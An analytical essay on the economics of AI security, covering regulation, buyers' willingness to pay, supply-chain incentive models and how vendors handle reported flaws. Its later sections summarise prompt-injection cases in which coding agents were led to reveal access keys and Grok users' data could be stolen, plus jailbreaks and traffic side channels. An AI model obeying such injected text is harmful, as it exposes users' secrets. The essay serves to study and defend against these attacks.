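A regulator can challenge a security claim without measuring the product's security. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software went into home security systems and touch panels. The company had claimed that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could trick the system with a photo or video image. The FTC alleged that the company did not have adequate evidence for this claim.

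The complaint also covered IntelliVision's claims about its software's accuracy, bias and training data. The company had said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

The case ended in a settlement. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy and effectiveness. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the proposed terms also barred misleading statements about the software's ability to tell a live person from an image. The company could not claim the software was free of bias unless it could show "competent and reliable testing". The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* adds that the order lasts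 for 20 years.

The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for its anti-spoofing claim, but did not find that a photo would have fooled the system. This made the FTC's task easier, because it did not have to show that the software was weak. Households could hardly have shown that the company lacked evidence. They could have held a photo up to the camera, but if that failed, a better photo or a video might still have worked.

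This approach works only against specific claims. IntelliVision got into trouble for promising that a particular attack would fail. A vendor that tells the broker its assistant has "enterprise-grade security" has promised almost nothing a regulator could check, and one that does not mention prompt injection has promised even less. Strict enforcement might therefore lead some vendors to say less about security, although it would make the remaining claims more believable.

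### Would buyers pay if they could see?

Better information would improve security only if buyers were willing to pay for more secure products. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 610 people in a simulated online shop. Participants earned 20 coins, worth two cents each, for a standard basket. A basket personalised by an AI system earned them 35 coins but required them to share personal data. That data might then leak to a seller's pricing program, which would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase.

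Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the rest knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same chance of losing 30 coins through a lottery, with no leak. When people knew the odds, about half chose the AI basket, whether or not they faced a possible leak. When they knew only the range, 56% of the comparison group chose it, compared with 42% of people who shared information about their preferences and 34% of those who shared their age, gender and income. Sellers can evidently lose some customers when the risk to data is vague.

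Participants then bid for a privacy label that would identify unsafe AI systems and so remove the risk of a leak in a second round. The program drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price. With this method, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. The label could be worth at most 15 coins in money, the difference between the two baskets. People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and people who had not used it bid 13.6.

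Erlei and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that demand for labels was strong and that users even overpaid. Fifteen coins was also the middle of the range of possible bids, where unsure participants may settle. Bids were similar in the comparison group, which could pay to avoid the lottery, so participants may have been protecting their coins more than their privacy. The sums were about 30 cents, and the label was always right.

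Zou put larger sums in front of people, but only hypothetically. Each of the 1,999 users made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. From these choices Zou calculated what each feature was worth:

- $11.20 a month for no human review of conversations
- $6.46 for no sponsored answers
- $2.97 for no use of conversations in training

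Users valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive. In real life, only 18% of them had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves. Better information might change what people do, although people who care more about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy.

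Both experiments measured how much participants valued privacy, not resistance to attack. A company can keep a promise not to train on conversations through its own conduct alone, but no vendor can promise that attackers will fail. The participants were also protecting themselves, while the broker would be paying mainly to protect its 10,000 customers and might bid much less.

People also seem to value protections that they can understand. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support rated different controls. They gave the highest ratings to controls that let them delete what they had said, ahead of more technical options such as processing data only on their own device. Many doubted that the controls would work as promised. Participants recognised that extra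 login checks were protective but were less willing to use a chatbot that had them. A defence against prompt injection is harder to explain than any of these controls, and users don't notice when it works.

Labels could show buyers a product's defences if buyers believed them. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which standardised privacy labels and seals led people to make more cautious choices, but also studies that found that Apple's privacy labels did not always match what apps did with data.

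Security is easier to label in connected devices than in AI products. Singapore introduced security labels in 2020 for products like routers and cameras, and some of the basic requirements for such labels are features that someone can check directly, such as whether each device has its own password and whether the maker supplies updates. A label for an AI assistant could similarly record whether it asks for approval before sending files outside the firm. But to rate how well the underlying model resists manipulation, the label would have to give the model version and the test date, and the broker would have to notice when the vendor switched models.

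## Do competition and the supply chain push security up or down?

The model provider, the vendor and the broker all affect how well the broker's assistant resists a hostile email. Each company's security work partly protects the others, and each has rivals that may be spending less. Economists who have modelled such situations disagree about whether this raises or lowers security spending. Their answers depend mostly on how the companies share the money and whether being first to market is profitable.

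### When one firm's security protects another

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models two parties whose efforts together determine whether a system fails. Each weighs the cost of its own effort against its own loss from a failure and ignores the other's loss. In the simplest case, failure depends only on the sum of their efforts.

Suppose the parties are the vendor and the model provider, and protection works as it did for the broker: the chance of a theft is 20%, and spending $100,000 halves it. A theft would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business and the provider $1.125 million. Alone, the vendor would spend $100,000 and the provider would spend $50,000. But once the vendor has spent $100,000, another dollar from the provider would reduce the provider's expected loss by only 56 cents, so the provider spends nothing. Counting both companies' losses, the best total is $150,000.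 The vendor would still pay for all the protection even if the provider could supply it for a quarter less, because the vendor has more to lose.

Varian also found that reliability never improves, and can get worse, when the parties act in turn rather than at the same time, because whoever goes first can leave the work to the other. If the vendor acted first in this example, it would do best to spend nothing and rely on the provider's $50,000, and the chance of a theft would rise from 10% to 13%. AI companies mostly act in the less harmful order, since the provider trains the model before the vendor builds on it.

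When a system is only as secure as its weakest part, neither company gains by spending more than the other. The provider stops at $50,000, so the vendor does too, although the best amount is about $77,000 each. They could get stuck at any amount from zero to $50,000, though Varian thought they would probably settle on the highest. If both had the same costs and the same amount to lose, there would be no shortfall.

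AI products mix these cases. The protection from a better-trained model and a guardrail roughly adds up, since each stops some attacks the other misses. However, if the vendor lets the assistant send files anywhere, the provider's training cannot fully make up for that. Conversely, a strict limit on what the assistant can do may protect the records even if the model is easy to fool.

Even a firm that protects itself well can be exposed to threats through other firms. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb with its own passengers' bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that a dangerous bag will transfer from it. An explosion costs 1,000. Screening costs 95 but covers only an airline's own passengers.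 The table shows one airline's expected costs.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 95 | 295 |
| It does not screen | 100 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 5 if the other airline also screens, but costs it 15 if the other does not. So either both screen and pay 95 each, or neither does and they lose 280 each. If neither screens, an industry association might be enough to get both to start together, because neither would then gain by stopping.

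An agreement would be harder to keep if screening cost 150. Each airline would still be better off if both screened, at a cost of 150 instead of 280, but either could save 50 by quietly stopping while the other continued. With these figures, the incentive to stop exists at any screening cost between 100 and 280, while between 80 and 100 the airlines only need to coordinate.

The broker could be in the same position if its assistant exchanged emails with the assistants of the insurers whose policies the broker sells. A filter that trusts known senders fails when an attacker hijacks a known sender's assistant. In a later version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that the incentive to invest can fall almost to zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. The broker can depend less on its partners' security by treating their emails as untrusted too, but it would lose some of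 the convenience of connecting the assistants.

### Selling early and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can release a product early with more bugs or later with fewer. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, so a $300,000 fix costs $300 per customer for 1,000 customers and $3 for 100,000. A company that expects its market to grow therefore has a reason to release early and fix bugs later. A carmaker has much less reason to do this because it must pay for every car it recalls.

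Early release is not necessarily bad for society, since customers may prefer a flawed product now to a better one next year. *Sell First, Fix Later* found that a monopolist releases its software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patches.

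For AI products, the repair half of this bargain is less dependable because some attacks, including prompt injection, have no known complete fix. A vendor that runs its assistant online can still update a guardrail for every customer overnight, which is even cheaper than issuing a patch. The people who benefit from an early release also don't always bear the risk. The broker chose to buy the assistant early, which exposed its 10,000 customers to a risk they had not chosen.

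The same pressure may affect companies that develop AI models. Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety and security. Careful development takes longer, and the first company to market may win customers who find it hard to switch, or get scarce chips, data and staff before its rivals.

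Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that coming first is an advantage, and they admitted that it might not be. Companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies have found that this often outweighs the benefits of being first. Askell and colleagues also noted that a company far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, so the temptation should be greatest when rivals are close together.

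### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

In October 2026 a more detailed model reached a more hopeful conclusion about competition. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one model provider and two or more firms that use its model and compete with each other. The example is a group of travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The companies act in this order:

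1. The provider decides how many examples to collect for safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how many more examples to collect for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, which determines their prices.

At each step, the companies know what has already happened and anticipate what will happen next. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

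$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the amount that accidents add before anyone collects extra examples. The provider collects n examples and the agency collects k. Tsoy raises n to a power ρ between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are more general and so less useful to any one agency. If ρ is 0.5, then 250,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 500 of the agency's own. The number β determines how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate. Tsoy based the formula on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows. The formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for the chance of a security breach, and the broker's formula was the case where β is 1.

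Each agency wants a certain total amount of protection and collects enough examples to make up what the provider has not covered. If it wants protection equivalent to 1,000 of its own examples and the provider has supplied the equivalent of 500, it collects another 500. When the provider does more, the agencies do that much less, so total protection stays the same until the provider alone covers everything the agencies want. This is like Varian's case in which protection depends on the sum of two parties' efforts.

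In this economic model, the provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety. A safer AI model is worth more to an agency, and the two split the extra value according to their bargaining power. If the provider has half the power, each extra dollar of value to the agency raises the fee by 50 cents. The provider gets less if it charges by the token, because fees that rise with use make each sale more expensive for the agency. Tsoy therefore found that providers invest more when they charge a flat subscription.

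Either way, the provider receives only part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little. Suppose ten agencies each want the equivalent of 1,000 of their own examples. An agency's own examples cost $100 each, and the provider's cost $1 each. With ρ at 0.5, the industry's total cost is lowest, at $750,000, when the provider collects 250,000 examples and each agency collects 500. If the provider receives half the value, it collects only 62,500 examples, each agency collects 750, and the total cost rises to $812,500.

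In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but leaves the chatbots just as safe, because the agencies collect the examples it doesn't. With enough agencies, the provider does all the collecting and the agencies do none. If the provider then cuts back, the chatbots are less safe, at least until the agencies start collecting again.

Competition affects the agencies differently, leading them to invest more than is best for the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy also compared the agencies' investment with the level that is best for market welfare, which adds customers' benefits from the products to the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose products are partial substitutes (γ, Tsoy's measure of how interchangeable they are,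 is 0.5), with β at 1. It assumes that the agencies collect at least some examples themselves.

| Each agency's protection compared with | Two agencies | Ten agencies |
|---|---|---|
| The level best for industry profit | 15% more | 100% more |
| The level best for market welfare | 13% less | 3% more |

So ten agencies invest twice as much as is best for their industry, but only slightly more than is best when benefits to customers are included. Adding competitors also does not necessarily make each product safer. Under the same formulas, each of the ten agencies has a third less protection than each of the two, because it sells less and so loses less from accidents. Tsoy notes that competition reduces the profits that firms could invest.

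A minimum safety standard never lowers protection in this model. A standard for the agencies changes nothing if it is below what they already do. A higher one makes them collect more, and the provider does at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the provider, the agencies may do less, but total protection does not fall. The main danger is a standard so strict that agencies stop using the model or the provider leaves the market.

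### Customers' losses and attackers who adapt

Tsoy assumes that only the agencies pay for accidents, but also finds that if the provider takes over part of their losses, it charges a higher fee and the amount of protection stays the same.

The assumption that fees are negotiated is a bigger one. A large bank may negotiate with an AI provider, but a small vendor usually pays the published price. The model also depends on the agencies bearing the cost of their accidents. If an attacker copies the broker's customer records and nobody finds out how, the theft may cost the broker very little, and in the model it then has hardly any reason to invest.

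Market welfare, Tsoy's main measure of what is good for society, leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Including that harm, as Tsoy does in an appendix, can reverse the conclusion about overinvestment. Suppose that customers lose three times as much as the firm, as in the broker's case, and that more training could eventually prevent nearly all of this harm. Ten agencies would then have about 54% of the best level of protection, instead of exceeding it by 3%, and two agencies would have about 49%.

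If training cannot prevent most of the harm, taking that harm into account can justify spending less on safety. A safer product is cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it, and the extra sales cause more accidents that nobody can prevent. But this is a reason to sell less of the product, which a regulator could achieve without making it less safe.

The scaling law is the weakest part of the model as a description of attacks. It may suit a chatbot that gives wrong advice by mistake, since such mistakes do not change in response to the chatbot's training. But attackers adapt, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated a model that researchers had trained to ignore injected instructions. More training examples may still help, but the smooth decline in the formula is unlikely to hold against someone looking for a way around the training.

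Varian briefly considered an attacker who responds to the defender's effort, which makes the outcome change much more abruptly. In that model, the chance of failure depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender has more to gain relative to its costs, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has more to gain relative to its costs, the defender raises its effort to its limit and the attacker still keeps trying. Small changes in the cost of attacking could then matter more than the number of competitors.

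Tsoy also assumes that safety training does not make an AI model less useful. That seems reasonable for some kinds of training, including the one Nasr and colleagues defeated, but it does not fit guardrails that block legitimate emails or limits that stop an assistant from searching the customer database. A firm that adds those protections may lose customers to a rival that does not, so competition could push spending down. Tsoy says the analysis covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and it is more convincing for ordinary mistakes than for deliberate attacks.

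### Can a weak rule make products less safe?

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a different conclusion about minimum standards. In their model, a provider brings a product up to some level of safety, and a single vendor can then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, and the two companies agree on how to split it before either invests. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so a given level of safety costs less in total when both companies contribute than when one does it all.

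In their worked example, revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum for the vendor only.

| Minimum for the vendor's product | Safety added by the provider | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
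| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe than no minimum. The provider knows that the vendor must reach 0.4 anyway, so it stops investing. It saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The vendor must reach the minimum alone, and its profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues used a minimum of 0.49, just below the unregulated level, and proved that for any split in which both companies receive something, some minimum below the unregulated level will make the product less safe.

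Standards for both companies can avoid this. If the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the vendor a level of 1, each company spends 0.25 and receives 0.5, so both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. A private promise would not have achieved this, because once the provider had invested, the vendor would have gained by adding less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

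Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But Laufer and colleagues do include a bargain, and its timing seems to matter most. In their model, the companies fix the split in advance, so the provider can push work onto the vendor without receiving a smaller share. In Tsoy's model, the companies agree on the fee after the provider has invested. If the provider does less, the agency expects to spend more on safety and gains less from using the model, so it pays a lower fee, and the provider bears part of the cost that it passes on.

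A similar arrangement would have prevented the backfiring in the table. Suppose the provider also had to bear half of any increase in the vendor's costs. With a minimum of 0.4, the provider would still save 0.0625 by cutting its own work to zero, but it would lose 0.05 in revenue and pay about 0.05 towards the vendor's extra costs, so it would keep investing.

The effect of a weak minimum also depends on how costs rise. In Tsoy's model, agencies pay the same for every example, so they already fill any gap the provider leaves, and a weak minimum doesn't require them to do more. In Laufer and colleagues' model without regulation, the vendor adds the same amount whatever the provider does, so the provider loses revenue if it cuts back. A weak minimum removes part of that loss.

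A small AI vendor that pays a published price for each token probably more closely resembles the vendor Laufer and colleagues describe, because the price doesn't fall when the vendor has to spend more on its own security. A large customer that renegotiates its contract every year more closely resembles one of Tsoy's agencies. Competition among providers could also protect the small vendor by letting it switch to a more resistant model, but only if it can tell which model that is. A regulator that doesn't know which description fits would be safer setting standards for both the provider and the vendor than setting a weak standard for the vendor alone.

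### Does rivalry punish careful companies?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies which invest heavily in reducing risks "may face competitive disadvantages". For example, a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The report adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a related argument about companies that use AI agents. Because AI is getting cheaper much faster than people are getting better at checking its work, each company can profit from using agents whose work nobody has verified, while others bear some of the risk.

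Neither source settles how competition affects security. Bengio and colleagues describe the danger as a possibility, and they focus mainly on the most capable models rather than products like the broker's assistant. Catalini and colleagues present a theory and do not measure what companies do.

Tsoy's result does not refute them, because nobody in Tsoy's model can gain by releasing a product earlier. In the main version, the provider has no rivals. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers and concludes that competition would lower their fees but leave their safety investment unchanged, provided that customers find it costly to switch. Those providers still choose only how much to invest, not when to release.

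The two arguments can also both be right. Competition might make companies release products sooner and with more flaws, then spend more on fixing them, as Arora, Caulkins and Telang found for the company with the more valuable product. The effect on customers would depend on how much damage attackers could do before the fixes arrived, and whether the flaws could be fixed at all.

I think the race argument is stronger for new products and Tsoy's is stronger for established ones, but only data can show whether this is right.

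### What data would help

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) shows how to study part of the question in ordinary software. Several vendors often have the same flaw because they use the same code, but some face more competitors than others. The study compared how long these vendors took to release a patch and found that competition affected the timing, both between vendors in the same market and between vendors in different markets that shared the flaw.

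Researchers could do something similar with AI products, since a few companies' models underlie most of the best-known agents. When someone publishes a new attack on one of those models, they could run it against every product built on that model, then repeat the test a month later with the same number of attempts per product. If vendors with many close competitors had improved more, that would support Tsoy. They would need to let the attacker adapt each time, because otherwise a vendor could do well just by blocking the published wording.

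That test would measure repairs but not whether providers rush their releases. To test the race argument, researchers would need to know how long each model provider spent on security testing before each release, and whether it tested for less time when a rival had just released a model or was about to. They could then check whether the models that had less testing were easier to attack. A provider might also shorten its testing because its tools had improved, so shorter testing alone would not show that competition was the cause.

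Outsiders can run the attacks, but they usually cannot see when testing began or what a company decided to leave out. A regulator or an independent evaluator with access to providers' internal records could collect this information and publish it without naming the companies. Spending data would be less useful, because a company can spend more on security and still release a less secure product if it also gives its agents more to do.

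## What do vendors do when someone reports a flaw?

Some people who find a way to attack an AI product report it to the vendor, which saves the vendor the work of searching for the flaw itself. A company that wants reports can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, and if it also pays for valid ones, it runs a bug bounty programme. Once it has a fix, it may publish an advisory telling customers what was wrong and which versions to replace. It can also obtain a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that includes the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from 2025.

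### Which reports vendors invite

The most complete study of these policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It covers 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. For each company, the researchers searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the standard file where websites list security contacts, and the company's own site. They collected 168 documents and picked out 422 passages about AI. Two of the researchers separately classified 100 of these passages and mostly agreed, and one then classified the rest.

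Of the 264 vendors, 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The other 36% had no reporting channel that the team could find. So 44% lacked the published rules for reporting flaws that ETSI's baseline requires. Some of these companies may have little need for such rules. Data science platforms were the most likely to have no channel, at 68%, and outsiders may find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot. Many of the vendors are also young. But publishing an email address costs almost nothing, although someone then has to read the reports.

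Only 18% of the vendors (48 companies) mentioned AI in their policies. The share was 48% among model providers. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded particular flaws.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
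| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few policies. If one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would have risen from 27% to 36%. Only ten of the 264 vendors had policies that explicitly accepted prompt injection, so the 71% figure does not show broad agreement among vendors.

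Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept a flaw when its description names a familiar kind of damage, such as a stranger reading a customer's files, and hesitate when it names a type of attack or an unwelcome chatbot response. A prompt injection that exposes customer files fits both descriptions, so whether anyone gets paid for reporting it can depend on how the policy is worded. One could also read the table as showing that vendors welcome reports of whatever would hurt them. Model extraction fits this reading because the vendor loses its own property, which is the reason Google's policy gives. Unauthorised access and data poisoning fit less well, since they also harm customers.

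### Vendors that say nothing

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and gave researchers guidance. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to an existing policy. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered a separate contact for AI problems but no reward.
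- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accepted reports of flaws but had not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Of these, 96 had no channel for flaws of any kind, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

Vendors rarely refuse reports of AI flaws. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the bank Nubank also excluded them but described the exclusion as temporary. Much more often, a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, and it is hard to tell what that means. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention them, yet the company fixed a reported prompt injection flaw and published an advisory.

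When a vendor's policy on reporting flaws doesn't mention AI, someone who reports a flaw in an AI product cannot know whether the vendor will treat it as a flaw, pay for it or take legal action. Of the vendors whose policies mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of those whose policies did not. The policies that mentioned AI were also twice as likely to commit the vendor to a response time. The vendors that mentioned AI are mostly larger companies with longer policies, so mentioning AI probably did not cause these differences.

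Vendors that published rewards for AI flaws usually paid at least as much for them as for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. Of 33 such programmes, 20 used the same price scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one.

The policies are also changing quickly. The first mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found was Tripadvisor's exclusion in December 2018. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Vendors reacted faster to prompt injection than to older problems such as model extraction. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

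Piao and colleagues could not see private programmes, internal testing or what vendors did with the reports they received, so some companies that are silent on AI flaws may handle them well. But the study may also make vendors in general look better than they are, because Gartner's lists favour established products. The team's preliminary look at smaller vendors suggested that they had not yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies. The company that sold the insurance broker its assistant would probably be one of these smaller vendors.

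### Three coding agents, October 2025 to August 2026

A good policy does not guarantee a good response. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published a prompt injection flaw in three products that work on software projects hosted on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The flaw let outsiders make the agents reveal passwords and access keys. Two of the three companies were in Piao and colleagues' most encouraging group.

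The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* gives the critics' account. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, asked whether the method could expose more sensitive data, and learned that it could. In November it raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, and paid $500 in March. None of the three companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE number, although Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation.

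According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three vendors confirmed the report. Anthropic withdrew one of the tools its agent could use. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the instructions its model receives. GitHub thanked the researchers for starting useful internal discussions but classified the problem as a known limitation of the design. Guan thought Anthropic's and Google's changes left the underlying weakness in place because the agents still had more tools than their jobs required. However, Guan had not made a full attempt to get past Anthropic's fix.

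The $100 bounty attracted attention because it was so small for a flaw that scored 9.4. The amount may reflect the programme's price list more than how seriously engineers took the flaw, and security researchers also gain from the publicity. But a criminal might pay far more than $100 for a way to steal other companies' access keys, and researchers who need the money will look for flaws elsewhere.

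The same products were in the news again that summer. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub integration, one after another as Anthropic patched them. This time the vendors were more open. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE number, and that Google gave a severity score of 10 and changed the rules for when its agent trusts its input. OpenAI, whose agent Codex had a flaw too, released protections. SC Media adds that Novee Security found similar configurations in many other software projects, and that the vendors' changes to their own projects would not necessarily fix these.

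The criticism in April may have worked, but the flaws also differed. Meged's were partly mistakes in the ordinary software around the model, which vendors are used to patching and numbering.

### Grok and ChatGPT

On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told xAI that an attacker could obtain private data from users of its chatbot Grok, including their names, rough locations and conversations. Adversa AI sent the report directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Adversa AI published its findings the next day but withheld the material needed to repeat the attack.

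Nearly all that is public about this case comes from Adversa AI, which sells a product that it says can stop this kind of attack. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives the same dates but no explanation from xAI. xAI may have been working on a fix that took longer than expected, but it could still have answered an email in the meantime. Adversa AI allowed 78 days before publishing, while researchers who report flaws in ordinary software often allow 90.

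Adversa AI also used the technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but did not tell Google because jailbreaks are outside the scope of Google's disclosure programme. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and Adversa AI could not tell why. Google may have lost little in this case, but the technique that jailbroke one product allowed data theft in another, so a company that declines reports of jailbreaks may miss early warning of data theft. Piao and colleagues note that Google has a separate programme for reports of abuse.

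OpenAI handled a comparable report much better. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw that let private information leave a ChatGPT conversation without the user's knowledge. When the researchers reported it, OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point Research published its account on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. It also described a separate flaw in Codex, which OpenAI patched on 5 February, 51 days after receiving a report. Later in the year, Check Point Research found another flaw, which let data pass between ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI fixed that too, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

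Check Point Research does not give the date of its first report, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took. OpenAI also had an easier task than a company trying to make a model ignore hostile text, because the flaw was in the computing environment where ChatGPT runs code, which engineers can fix without retraining the model. But Adversa AI argues that xAI's problem could also be fixed without retraining, by having the software around Grok require the user's consent before it sends data to a new address.

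### One flaw and many vendors

Comparing Grok with ChatGPT is unsatisfactory because the flaws and the researchers were different. A better comparison would show how several companies responded to the same report, and *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) comes close to this. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, found that someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic could often tell whether the user was asking a chatbot about a particular topic. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic with no false alarms.

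McDonald and Bar Or told the affected providers in June 2025. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself introduced fixes, while other providers declined or never replied. Each of the three remedies that the researchers tested reduced the risk, but none gave complete protection. That gave providers an argument for declining, though four of their competitors thought a partial fix was worth having. xAI's response also suggests that its silence over Grok was not a settled policy of ignoring researchers.

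Vendors gave mixed responses to reported flaws before chatbots, too. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) describes how researchers told 12 large companies, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, that outsiders could copy the AI models inside their mobile apps. Five replied. One had not known about the problem, another had not known what harm it could do, and two said they had no practical solution. The fifth, whose encryption had failed to protect its models, began work on better protection. The companies' own property was at risk, so indifference to other people's losses cannot explain why the other seven did not reply.

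Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues told several companies that their commercial language software had a flaw in how it handled text encoding, the codes that computers use to store characters. A change to the text that a reader could not see could alter what the software did. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not introduce fixes at the time, according to Piao and colleagues. Several large providers now have a programme or contact for AI problems, so a researcher with a similar finding would at least know where to send it.

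### The "by design" dispute

Vendors that exclude AI flaws often explain why. Among those whose reasons Piao and colleagues recorded, eight said that the attacks had too little demonstrable effect, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the behaviour consistently, and four that the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, said that they could not fix the problem directly.

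A bounty programme works well when each payment lets the vendor fix a flaw. Suppose a vendor pays $500 for every new wording that gets past its safeguards, and a researcher uses an automated tool to find 1,000 of them. The vendor has spent $500,000, but its product is about as easy to fool as before, because the tool could easily find another thousand. The money would do more good if spent on training or on limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by seeking reports of universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, so that its engineers learn something general from each report it pays for.

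Google rejects jailbreak reports on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing. It is weaker when the chatbot writes a phishing email, because the victim is outside the session, although the fraudster could have written the email without help. It does not apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim.

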